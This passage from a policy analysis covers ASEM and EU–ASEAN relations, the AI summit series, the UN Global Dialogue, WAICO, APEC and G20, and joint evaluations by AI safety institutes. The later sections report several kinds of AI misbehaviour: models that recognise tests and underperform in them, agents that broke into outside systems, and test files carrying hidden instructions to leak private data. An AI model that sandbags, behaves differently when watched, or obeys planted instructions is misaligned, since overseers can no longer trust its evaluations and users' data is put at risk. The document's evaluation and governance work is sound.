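In *The Asia-Europe meeting and inter-regionalism* (2004), the political economist Christopher Dent proposed a more demanding standard for ASEM, under which its members had to consider their partnership's effects on the rest of the world as well as on each other. He called a forum's contribution to wider international order its "multilateral utility", which should make the work of global organisations such as the WTO easier. Rüland connects the idea with three of the seven functions: building institutions, rationalizing global talks and putting new subjects on their agendas.

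A researcher could test whether a forum does this by following one proposal through the records. Suppose Asian and European ministers agreed on a rule for reporting serious AI incidents. Their delegations would first have to propose the rule at the UN, where they had previously disagreed or said nothing. The UN would then have to adopt it, or reach a decision sooner than it otherwise would have. Governments outside the forum should not have been moving towards the same position at the same speed, because that would suggest a common cause outside the forum. A chair's statement that repeats what the UN has already agreed on would not meet the first condition.

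ASEM's record on this test is poor. At the Bangkok summit, leaders promised to complement and reinforce the WTO's efforts to strengthen the trading system. Twelve years later, López i Vidal concluded that the members had been unable to agree on a common position for the WTO or the UN. Yeo added that they had neither shaped the WTO's agenda nor pushed effectively for reform of the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. In 2019 Rüland, drawing on several earlier books about interregional forums, still found few examples of effective rationalizing and agenda-setting. Dent himself preferred the term "multilateral deference" for what ASEM did in practice, meaning that members discussed items due to come up in global negotiations and left the decisions to those negotiations.

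Yeo suggested that ASEM's environment ministers could narrow the gap between the EU, China and India on climate policy before the 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen. The idea was reasonable because all three were ASEM members. But the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa largely settled the Copenhagen accord in a meeting that did not include the EU.

A stronger claim for ASEM is that it helped prepare China to join the WTO. China was a founding member of ASEM in 1996 and joined the WTO in 2001. In between, it took part in ASEM, whose statements endorsed WTO rules and whose working meetings followed them. Commission officials told Doidge that this gave China useful training in multilateral diplomacy and let the Europeans test how serious its leaders were. One official described the spread of global rules to member states as ASEM's greatest success. After China and Vietnam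 had joined the WTO, ASEM's economic talks seemed to lose their purpose.

Although the timing fits, China might have joined when it did without ASEM. It had applied in 1986, ten years before ASEM existed, and it wanted the trade benefits of membership. It also had to negotiate terms separately with the United States and the EU. The officials who credited ASEM were judging a process their institution had helped to run. ASEM may have made entry easier, but the interviews can't show that it changed the outcome or the date.

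In this case ASEM's members were also learning rules that others had already made. The same is true of human rights, since the Seoul statement of 2000 took its principles from a 1993 UN conference in Vienna. Doidge is right to count this work, because helping existing rules spread is useful. But it differs from preparing new decisions for a global body, and only preparing new decisions would help where no global rule exists yet, as with tests for dangerous AI capabilities.

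UN voting records would allow a more systematic check. A researcher could measure how often each Asian state voted with the EU members before and after it joined ASEM, and compare the change with that of Asian states still outside. This is possible because ASEM grew in stages. India, Pakistan and Mongolia joined roughly a decade after the founders, and New Zealand joined in 2010. The ten countries that entered the EU in 2004 would be less useful, because they joined ASEM at the same time and any change in their votes could come from EU membership. The same method would work for treaty signatures. The researcher would have to exclude resolutions and treaties that nearly every state supports.

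Doidge and Rüland instead use official statements, press reports, interviews and the histories of particular negotiations. This evidence is good for finding out how a government came to accept a rule, but much less useful for working out what the government would have done without the forum.

### Two critical readings

Alfredo Robles thinks much of the theory starts from a mistake. In *The Asia-Europe Meeting* (Robles, 2008), he treats the Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM) as a dialogue between two groups of states, whereas other scholars had treated it as two regions acting jointly to perform functions for the whole world. If Robles is right, ASEM's failure to streamline global talks is unsurprising, because the two regions were not acting jointly.

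Robles judged the quality of ASEM's discussions against conditions for an ideal dialogue that he drew from the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Tzvetan Todorov. In Habermas's version, roughly, everyone may raise and question any claim, and the better argument prevails even against a more powerful party. Robles found that ASEM rarely met these conditions, except in its discussion of the fight against international terrorism and in its cultural dialogue. His findings do not establish that these discussions led governments to change their counter-terrorism or cultural policies.

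A likely reason for the exceptions is that neither subject required one side to give way to the other. The Copenhagen summit took place a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when nearly every government felt threatened and could sign a declaration on cooperation without giving up much. Trade and human rights were harder because one side was asking the other to change its laws. Robles recommended more flexible arrangements that would let some members go further or faster than the rest.

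Rüland compared what members endorsed in the 2018 Brussels statement with how they behaved. He argues that they agreed on multilateralism only because they meant different things by it. The older EU members say they want general rules that apply even when a government finds them inconvenient. China and many other Asian governments put sovereign equality and non-interference first, and suspect that the European version is a way to preserve Western influence. Their common ground is what Rüland calls "diminished multilateralism", meaning loose consultation that leads to soft law at best.

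Rüland adds that members, including the Europeans, are selective in upholding the norms they endorse. The EU and China both defended the WTO in 2018, when President Trump's tariffs were hurting them. But the EU protected its farmers with subsidies and accused China of subsidising its own companies and forcing European investors to hand over technology. ASEM members also endorsed the Paris Agreement on climate change while China and Japan went on exporting coal-fired power plants. Finally, Rüland objects that governments and their officials run almost everything. ASEM's parliamentary meeting has little more than symbolic value, and diplomats lead the foundation that is supposed to involve civil society.

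He argues that to become a model for stronger cooperation, ASEM would need binding decisions, reliable coordination in global organisations and a secretariat to develop and monitor policy. He admits that diplomats from both regions are wary of these changes, which would weaken their governments' control of the agenda.

Rüland's account of the problem is better supported by evidence than his proposed solution. Doidge found that members valued ASEM partly because nobody would hold them to what they said, which made it easier to discuss sensitive subjects such as military rule in Myanmar. Binding decisions could make members less willing to discuss those subjects. China refused to have the South China Sea on the agenda even though ASEM's decisions were not binding, so it would hardly have agreed if they were.

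Members could create a secretariat without making any decision binding. It could record who had promised what, carry unfinished work from one meeting to the next and report on progress. This would fix the forgetfulness that the Commission official complained about. It would also help with promises of mutual restraint, because other members would notice a breach sooner. Governments would lose some freedom to let awkward promises lapse, which may be why they have not created a secretariat.

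### What a group can promise

A group can deliver only what its members let it commit to. Scholars call a group's ability to act as a single party its "actorness", and it can be high on one subject and very low on another.

EU members have handed over authority on trade, so the European Commission negotiates one agreement for all of them. They have kept far more control over foreign policy, and they publicly disagreed over the Iraq war. Greece and Hungary also weakened EU declarations on the South China Sea. A government negotiating with the EU therefore needs to know which powers the member states have transferred on the subject being negotiated.

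ASEAN has much less authority than the EU. In *Interregional and EU–ASEAN Relations*, Papatheologo (2014) attributes the difference to the organisations' purposes. European states integrated by sharing sovereignty and exercising it together, while Southeast Asian states, which were still building their nations and governments, used regional cooperation to consolidate their own sovereignty. ASEAN works by consensus, so a reluctant member can hold back the others. Its ten members contributed equally to its 2011 budget of $14 million, which left its secretariat with few resources for checking what they did.

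The EU and ASEAN opened negotiations on a free trade agreement in May 2007, but the talks soon stalled and the two sides put them on hold in 2009. Officially, the main obstacle was the EU's unwillingness to reward Myanmar's military government. Dosch thinks the deeper problem was that the EU asked for more than ASEAN could give. ASEAN's members ranged from very poor to very rich and had different political systems. The European Commission wanted a comprehensive agreement with legally binding provisions on services, intellectual property and governance. ASEAN preferred an agreement closer to the one it had with China, which focused on trade liberalisation.

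ASEAN's low capacity was only part of the problem. ASEAN could act as a group on subjects narrow enough for every member to accept, as it did in its agreement with China. The EU, which had the authority to commit its members to much more, also contributed by insisting on a package that ASEAN could not match.

The Commission then turned to individual countries, and at the Brussels summit in 2018 the EU concluded a free trade agreement with Singapore, its first with an ASEAN member. Rüland hopes such agreements can serve as precedents and eventually lead to one between the regions. They may, but a country that already has its own agreement has less to gain from waiting for its neighbours.

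The same mismatch could arise over AI testing. The EU already has binding obligations for general-purpose models, whereas ASEAN would need its members to agree before it could promise anything similar.

### Whether weak groups become stronger

Some scholars reply that a weak group can gain capacity from the talks. In 1996 ten East Asian governments with little experience of acting together met an EU that had established procedures for doing so. The East Asian governments had to agree on positions or risk being ineffective. Doidge describes how Thailand's coordination of the first summit became a lasting arrangement with one coordinator from ASEAN and one from Northeast Asia. In December 1997 the same ten governments and ASEAN's newest members, Laos and Myanmar, held the first meeting of ASEAN+3, which joins the ASEAN states with China, Japan and South Korea. ASEAN+3 has since grown into a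 network of about 60 forums, from technical meetings to summits.

Malaysia proposed an East Asian economic group in 1990, but American opposition and Japanese reluctance stopped it. The literature on the Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM) finds that much the same group existed within two years of ASEM's start.

But in 1996 the United States also dropped its objection to an East Asian group. In 1997 a financial crisis spread across the region, and governments there decided that neither Western powers nor existing organisations were helping enough. Yeo accepts that preparing for ASEM started a process of consultation among the Asian members, but she finds no solid proof that it was a major cause of the regional cooperation that followed, and she gives more weight to the crisis. The two accounts are compatible if ASEM gave officials practice in coordinating and the crisis gave them a reason to continue.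 Researchers cannot separate the two influences using this case alone, because both arrived at almost the same time.

Whatever coherence the Asian side gained did not last within ASEM. After India, Pakistan and Mongolia joined, the Asian membership no longer matched ASEAN+3 or any other regional group. China and Japan also disagreed about which countries belonged in East Asia. Enlargement gave ASEM more global influence but made it harder for the Asian side to take a common position.

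Human rights provide a second case for the more hopeful view. Dosch cites Manea, who argues that dealing with the EU led ASEAN to rethink its own approach to human rights. ASEAN adopted a human rights declaration in 2012. Dosch also thought that Myanmar, then opening up politically, was no longer an obstacle to relations between the regions. Its army seized power again in 2021, which shows that a government's conduct can differ from what a declaration says.

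Papatheologo describes a range of EU programmes to strengthen the ASEAN Secretariat, including staff exchanges with the European Commission. The aim was partly to create a better negotiating partner. The programmes may also have tilted ASEAN towards European methods, since staff trained by one partner will be familiar with that partner's procedures.

### What gives a forum influence

The best-supported condition is that someone funds the work that follows a meeting. The evidence comes from the independent evaluation of the Commission's programmes, which covered many projects over more than a decade. It concerns economic integration, conservation and energy, where ASEAN governments mostly wanted the help. Funding may achieve less when a government dislikes the goal.

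Only case studies support the other conditions. One is that each side must have authority over the subject being discussed. Yeo made this a precondition for ASEM to influence global affairs, which would require the Asian members to act as a single group and the EU to become more united. Dosch and Papatheologo also stress differences in capacity. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three draw heavily on relations between the EU and Southeast Asia, and a feature peculiar to those two regions would mislead them all.

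Forums also seem to have more influence when members want to join an existing system of rules. China's path into the WTO is the main example, and much of the evidence for ASEM's part in it comes from Commission officials. Keeping a record from one meeting to the next also appears to help. Doidge and Rüland infer this from the problems ASEM had without a secretariat. Testing it would require comparing ASEM with a similar forum that had a secretariat.

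The exceptions Robles found suggest that discussion goes best on subjects where no member has to make concessions. This finding is only about discussion and comes from a single forum. If it holds more widely, governments will find it easier to talk frankly about criminals who misuse AI than about limits on their own laboratories.

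## How summits and regional forums set the agenda for AI safety

Like the Asia-Europe Meeting, the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 has no secretariat, so each host has a large say in the agenda. Governments at the first summit talked mainly about the risk of frontier models causing a catastrophe. The declaration from the fourth summit hardly mentioned that risk.

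### How a subject enters and leaves an agenda

How a host or another proposer describes a problem influences which ministries send people and what counts as a solution. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government limited the subject to frontier AI and published a paper on how such models might cause harm. As a result, jobs, copyright and bias received less attention, although many critics wanted them to be the main topics.

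Officials then negotiate a text, usually from the host's draft. Because every delegation has to accept it, they may argue for hours over one word. A delegation that dislikes a sentence can get "will" changed to "may", or have a commitment moved into the introduction, where it commits nobody. Officials often settle these disputes by copying wording that their governments have already accepted elsewhere, so subjects that appeared in earlier texts are more likely to be included.

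Once leaders adopt a summit statement, their officials can cite it against anyone who wants to reopen a question it settled. But the next host doesn't have to continue the work. If it cares more about something else, it can drop a subject that nobody opposes, usually without announcing it.

### Severe risk from Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Host's name for it | Words from the text | Who endorsed it | Notable absences |
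|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | "severe risks" (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | "Inclusive and Sustainable" (title) | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, United Kingdom |
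| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | Almost 90 countries and organisations | None among the leading AI powers |

The signatories at Bletchley included the United States, China and India. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that harm could be deliberate or unintended.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that put safety alongside innovation and inclusivity. Ministers from a larger group of countries issued a more detailed statement the next day. Their examples of severe risk were a model that helps a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. They also planned to propose thresholds, levels of risk that would be too high without safeguards, in time for the next summit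 in France. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement, for reasons that remain unclear. Companies also made safety pledges in Seoul.

The Paris statement contained no risk thresholds. Its signatories, who included China and India, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Most of the text dealt with access to AI, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. The statement treated severe risk as a subject of the earlier summits and set out no further work on it.

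The two governments that refused to sign the Paris summit's text, Britain and the United States, gave nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

In New Delhi the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration. India had organised the summit around spreading AI's benefits, especially to developing countries. The declaration's initiatives were voluntary, and it included safety only as a general wish for trustworthy systems. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and could put the thresholds back on the agenda.

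### Hosts, governments and events

France chose the themes for its summit in 2024, while Joe Biden was still the American president, so the move away from severe risk began with France. The American refusal to sign had a different cause, since Biden's administration had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul but Donald Trump's refused three weeks after taking office.

Trump's administration accepted the New Delhi text a year later, probably because it contained little for Washington to reject. The administration's view of international rules had not softened. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told that summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

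A change of government explains less about Britain's position. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, but its complaint that the Paris text neglected security was close to the Conservatives' own priorities at Bletchley.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, which made governments more anxious about competition just before they met in Paris. This may have made some of them less willing to compromise, but it came too late to have determined France's themes. With only four summits, the best evidence is the order of events, which can't show how much each influence contributed to the agenda.

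The scientific report that governments agreed to support at Bletchley continued as the summits moved to new host countries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the work, and his team published a new edition shortly before the New Delhi summit. The team kept assessing dangerous capabilities while leaders turned to other subjects in their statements. A standing group with its own task seems to sustain attention to a subject better than a sentence in a declaration does.

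### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

The United Nations has made a similar arrangement for all its members. In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a separate scientific panel to supply it with evidence. Both cover only civilian AI, and neither can make binding rules.

The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair it together. According to a UN press release, the panel warned in its preliminary report that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the panel also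 warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 people and 163 countries. Either country count is far higher than the number of signatories at any AI summit. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

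Participants sent more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations beforehand. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Governments write the resolutions, so this difference helps explain why a process that began with a warning from scientists has moved towards development.

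The session ended with a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. No government has to adopt it, as with a chair's statement from an Asia-Europe Meeting. The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one was that AI holds promise if countries build "capacity, not access alone", and another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI. CADE also identifies human rights, child protection and international cooperation as recurring themes. None of these is specifically about dangerous capabilities.

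Some participants raised testing. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*, the EU argued that trust should not depend only on companies' own assessments, and called for audits and evaluation frameworks for high-risk systems. It also said that existing rules do not adequately address the problem of AI agents. But the three scholars found that delegations said very little about which forum should stop AI development from endangering peace or security. The scholars thought the Dialogue was more likely to produce commitments on access to technology.

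Capacity-building and safety can overlap. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, told the session that countries of the Global South generally lack capacity in technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). The effect of any UN fund on safety will depend on what it pays for. Testing laboratories would help with both aims, while data centres and general training might do nothing for safety.

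### What happened to one set of regional proposals

Experts from Europe, Canada, and Latin America and the Caribbean held closed workshops to prepare for the Dialogue. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs attended a session on the results. This gave the workshops a direct route into the UN process, but by then the co-chairs had circulated a first draft of the Dialogue's themes and structure.

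The experts argued that countries cannot govern what they lack the capacity to build. The co-chairs expressed much the same idea in what they said about capacity and access. This is only weak evidence that the experts influenced them, because governments around the world had put capacity-building first in their own submissions.

The workshops also supported an approach based on human rights. The EU and Uruguay, which belong to the regions involved, referred to international human rights law in their statements to the Dialogue, while the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The workshops may not explain this difference, because Australia used similar language without belonging to any of the three regions, and the EU had held this position for years.

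A third point was that governance should cover the whole chain of AI production, including its effects on the environment. One of the Dialogue's official themes was the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" of AI, and the EU added "environmental" when it repeated this list. The co-chairs' first area of agreement used the original six adjectives and left out "environmental", although that sentence would have been the easiest place to include it. The Dialogue may have addressed the environment elsewhere.

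On this evidence, the workshops may have helped delegations prepare, but they did not visibly change the UN's wording. They also did little to address severe risk. Their main themes included standards and data governance but no proposal for testing dangerous capabilities.

### AI in talks between regions

Other regional talks have mostly dealt with ordinary uses of AI.

| Talks | What the parties did on AI | Safety testing discussed? | Severe risk discussed? |
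|---|---|---|---|
| EU–ASEAN digital cooperation | Projects on AI governance, standards and online scams | Indirectly, through standards | Not visibly |
| ASEAN–Gulf–China summit, May 2025 | Plans for data security and shared training | No | No |
| ASEM human rights seminar, October 2025 | Recommendations on audits, risk assessment and monitoring | Yes, for effects on people's rights | No |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance and ethics | Voluntary advice to companies and governments | Yes, as advice | Barely |
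| ASEAN digital economy agreement | Plans for shared testbeds and safeguards | Yes, if governments carry out the plans | Depends on which models it covers |

ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026 and adopted a plan through 2030. *From Connectivity to Compliance*, a paper from the European research institute EIAS, reports that the plan supports globally aligned ways of classifying AI risk. This gives the EU an opening, because its AI Act sorts many uses of AI by risk. But a system that classes a hiring tool as high-risk does not give officials a way to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

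The EU's approach also looks expensive for Southeast Asian businesses. EIAS cites research that puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at up to €400,000 for a smaller company with a high-risk product, and at least 97% of ASEAN's businesses are small or medium-sized. Voluntary guidance is also more consistent with ASEAN's principle of non-interference.

The ASEAN guide, published in 2024, follows that approach. A 2025 supplement on generative AI added advice on testing and incident reporting. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that voluntary principles give poorer members time to catch up but could leave each country to copy the EU, the United States or China. It recommends a regional review of what members have done, which could also show outsiders which promises members are keeping.

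The digital economy agreement could go further than a guide, which can only recommend testing. The ITU expected it to be the first trade pact to require shared AI testbeds and common safeguards for "high-impact" models across ASEAN. Officials could use the testbeds to run the same tests. The testbeds' value for addressing severe risks would depend on whether "high-impact" includes foreign frontier models.

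The Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM) has tried a more open discussion, bringing about a hundred officials, academics and campaigners to Copenhagen for an informal seminar on AI and human rights, under rules that kept speakers anonymous. China co-organised it. The Asia-Europe Foundation's *23rd Informal Seminar on Human Rights* lists the participants' recommendations, including compatible methods for auditing AI systems, an observatory to follow new laws, and a group or periodic review to monitor progress. The last two would supply some of the record-keeping that ASEM lacks. But the participants can't commit their governments, and the recommendations cover privacy, discrimination and access to justice without mentioning catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

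### A choice of forums

Governments that dislike one forum's agenda can try another. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The code covers chemical and biological risks, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. ITU counted 49 jurisdictions that had endorsed it by mid-2025. Later supporters from outside the G7 could accept the code but had little say over its contents.

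BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, gave more weight to development and national sovereignty. In July 2025, its leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro calling for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance.

China has also created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian states among the founders, along with others such as Russia, Serbia, Cuba and Brazil. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Yet UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the ceremony, and the members promised to uphold the purposes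 of the UN Charter.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua's account contains no test methods or danger thresholds. The next day, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also announced 5,000 training places for developing countries. For many members, the training is a more immediate reason to join than anything the organisation may later do about frontier models.

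States can belong to several forums at once. Indonesia is a member of WAICO, ASEAN, BRICS and the G20, and can benefit from all four while their texts remain general. It would face a harder choice if WAICO adopted a testing standard that conflicted with one from the G7 or the EU, which could lead to the rival standards that Drezner's theory predicts. Unlike the summits, WAICO has a permanent headquarters, so China can keep a subject on the organization's agenda from year to year.

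### APEC and the G20 in late 2026

Xi promoted the new organisation at APEC's 2025 summit, which Trump did not attend. Leaders there adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 with an emphasis on growth and productivity. In July 2026, ministers from all 21 members, including the United States and China, endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). They did not define the phrase precisely enough for anyone to check compliance.

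China hosted the leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems and other labs had reported similar incidents, so the dangers were much easier to see than when governments met in Paris. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

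ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) predicted that China, as host, would push for AI regulation. The APEC leaders' text instead praised the group's efforts to advance discussion, such as its AI initiative. The digital dangers it covered were data breaches, online fraud and malicious use of technology; it did not mention loss of control. China did get its preferred title, an "Outlook" instead of the usual declaration, according to Al Bayan's *قمة «أبيك» تختار «رؤية» عنواناً لبيانها المشترك بدلاً من «إعلان»* (2026). A host can choose the theme and supply the draft, but consensus rules still let any member block wording, even after the incidents of 2026.

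Trump rejected global rules on AI, but not every international agreement. Four days before his speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, had signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes the declaration's aims as security and trusted supply, and Washington can choose its partners on both. Washington had also agreed to discuss AI risk directly with China.

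The United States has even more control over the G20 summit, which it will host in Florida on 14 and 15 December 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials planned to press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The United States has also cut 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, which lists innovation in AI among the summit's main subjects. On 4 December, *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026. Обновляется* (Волков, 2026) reported that Russia would send its foreign minister. If the final text omits oversight, that alone will not show that other members agree with the United States, because the host had excluded the subject in advance.

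### Broad forums and small ones

Guterres argued for broad forums at the launch of WAICO, saying that every nation needs a seat at the table. People in countries without frontier labs are exposed to misuse and accidents but have had little influence on the rules. A safety norm that only a dozen governments accept leaves large gaps, because models with published weights cross borders. Governments that helped write a norm should also find it easier to defend at home.

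Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, made the main argument for small groups, although she was defending the UN. She called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that she urged countries not to wait for it and pointed to coalitions from several regions that had moved first on climate change and human rights. A small group can include the people who know how to run the tests, and it has fewer members who might block a precise text.

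The summit texts became vaguer as the number of signatories grew from 28 countries to almost 90 countries and organisations, which seems to support her, but the hosts and subjects changed at the same time. Bletchley's signatories agreed on a clear warning about catastrophe even though they included rivals such as the United States and China. APEC, with only 21 members, could not repeat that warning in 2026. The position of the most powerful members appears to matter more than the number of participants.

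The size of a forum matters more once negotiators move from warning about risks to agreeing on test methods. Nearly two hundred delegations can't usefully draft a protocol for testing whether a model will help build a biological weapon, and publishing some of the details could be dangerous. A small group of technical bodies could write the protocol, and a broad forum could then decide whether to endorse it and who would pay for countries to use it. The smaller countries would need some of their own experts in the group that writes the tests, or they would only be asked to approve finished work.

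## How regulators turn shared wording into shared tests

Government testing institutes are the natural candidates to write such a protocol, and they have worked on shared methods since 2024. Before officials in one country can rely on a test done in another, the two governments must agree on what danger to test for, what the key words mean, how evaluators should run the test and what score should trigger action. Governments are closest to agreement on the danger and have made useful progress on methods, but they have no common threshold for action, and none accepts another's test of a frontier model as its own.

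### Describing the danger

The International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed at Bletchley to support, comes closest to a common description. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and his writers decide what goes in. The writers make no policy recommendations, and they describe disagreements among experts, such as the one about loss of control. A government can therefore back the report without committing to a policy. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), 29 governments back it, including China. The United States backed the first edition, in January 2025, but not the second, in February 2026.

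Bengio also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, an agreed list of what safety researchers should work on. Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries for two days in May 2026. A writing team had drafted the text from the International AI Safety Report and similar research agendas. It sent the draft to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds, aiming to keep only points with broad support. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and officials from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. Researchers from a Chinese government academy took part, but the contributor list includes nobody from the American centre.

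The group agreed that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. It estimated that models with published weights trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months. It also worried about the tests, because some models can now detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a testing company, found that one Claude model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how it would otherwise behave. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) highlights a related finding from the International AI Safety Report, that some models have begun to score below their real ability in safety tests.

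This is good evidence that researchers in rival countries see the danger in much the same way, but weaker evidence about their governments. The organisers invited people who already cared about safety, and, as Bengio and colleagues themselves point out, a company or country gives up very little by agreeing on what to research.

### Giving the same words the same meaning

The Singapore group also published a glossary, with a warning that other authors use the same words differently. "AI agent" is an example. Suppose a system works out how to do a ten-step task but waits for a person's approval before each step. The Singapore definition requires "little to no human oversight", so this system is not an agent. The institutes' network gives more weight to whether a system itself decides how to do a task, so this system might count as an agent under its definition. Two governments that agreed to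 report all serious incidents involving agents could therefore report different incidents if they used different definitions.

"Verification" could cause more trouble because it is used in two senses. In the Singapore glossary, it means showing that an AI system meets its specification. The World Internet Conference group uses it to mean checking whether companies and governments have kept their safety commitments. A Chinese and a European official could sign a promise to "cooperate on verification" when one expects an engineering project and the other expects inspections.

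The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a common AI vocabulary in 2022, before chatbots and agents came into wide use. Faveri and colleagues recommend settling definitions and measurements early, and cite nanotechnology as one case. The EU defined nanomaterials by particle size in 2011, but firms and regulators had no agreed way to measure the particles, so a research project, NanoDefine, had to develop one. AI negotiators could easily repeat this problem by defining a "dangerous capability" that nobody can yet measure consistently.

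### What happened when the institutes tested together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Shortly before the network's first meeting, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results.

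One test consisted of school-level maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final number from the text. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

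On a reading test that included some unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 when the British team tested it, 77.5 for Singapore's team and 82.7 for the American team. Most of this gap came from how the teams instructed the model, not from bugs. The Americans had asked it to reason first and had spent time improving their instructions, while the other two teams had kept theirs basic. Which score is more useful depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the best the model can do or how well it does for an ordinary user.

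Nine members, not including the United States, took part in a second exercise in 2025. They tested whether models' safeguards worked equally well in English and nine other languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

The same nine then tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one group of institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless but involved a file with hidden instructions to leak private data. An agent passed if it behaved safely and, on the harmless tasks, did not simply refuse. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%.

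A pass did not always mean that the safeguards had worked. In tasks involving private information, the smaller model did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results suspected that the model was worse at following harmful instructions in Farsi. If so, it would become less safe as its Farsi improved.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a separate set of hacking puzzles on two openly available models, changing one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text the model could process had almost no effect. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. The testers also found faults in the puzzles. The instructions for one gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

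These exercises focused on methods, and the samples were too small to rank the models with much confidence. None of the exercises helped decide whether a lab could release a model. They show that institutes can trace a disagreement to its cause when they can read each other's code and logs, which is harder when a lab gives them only a few days with an unreleased model.

### How one model gets two scores

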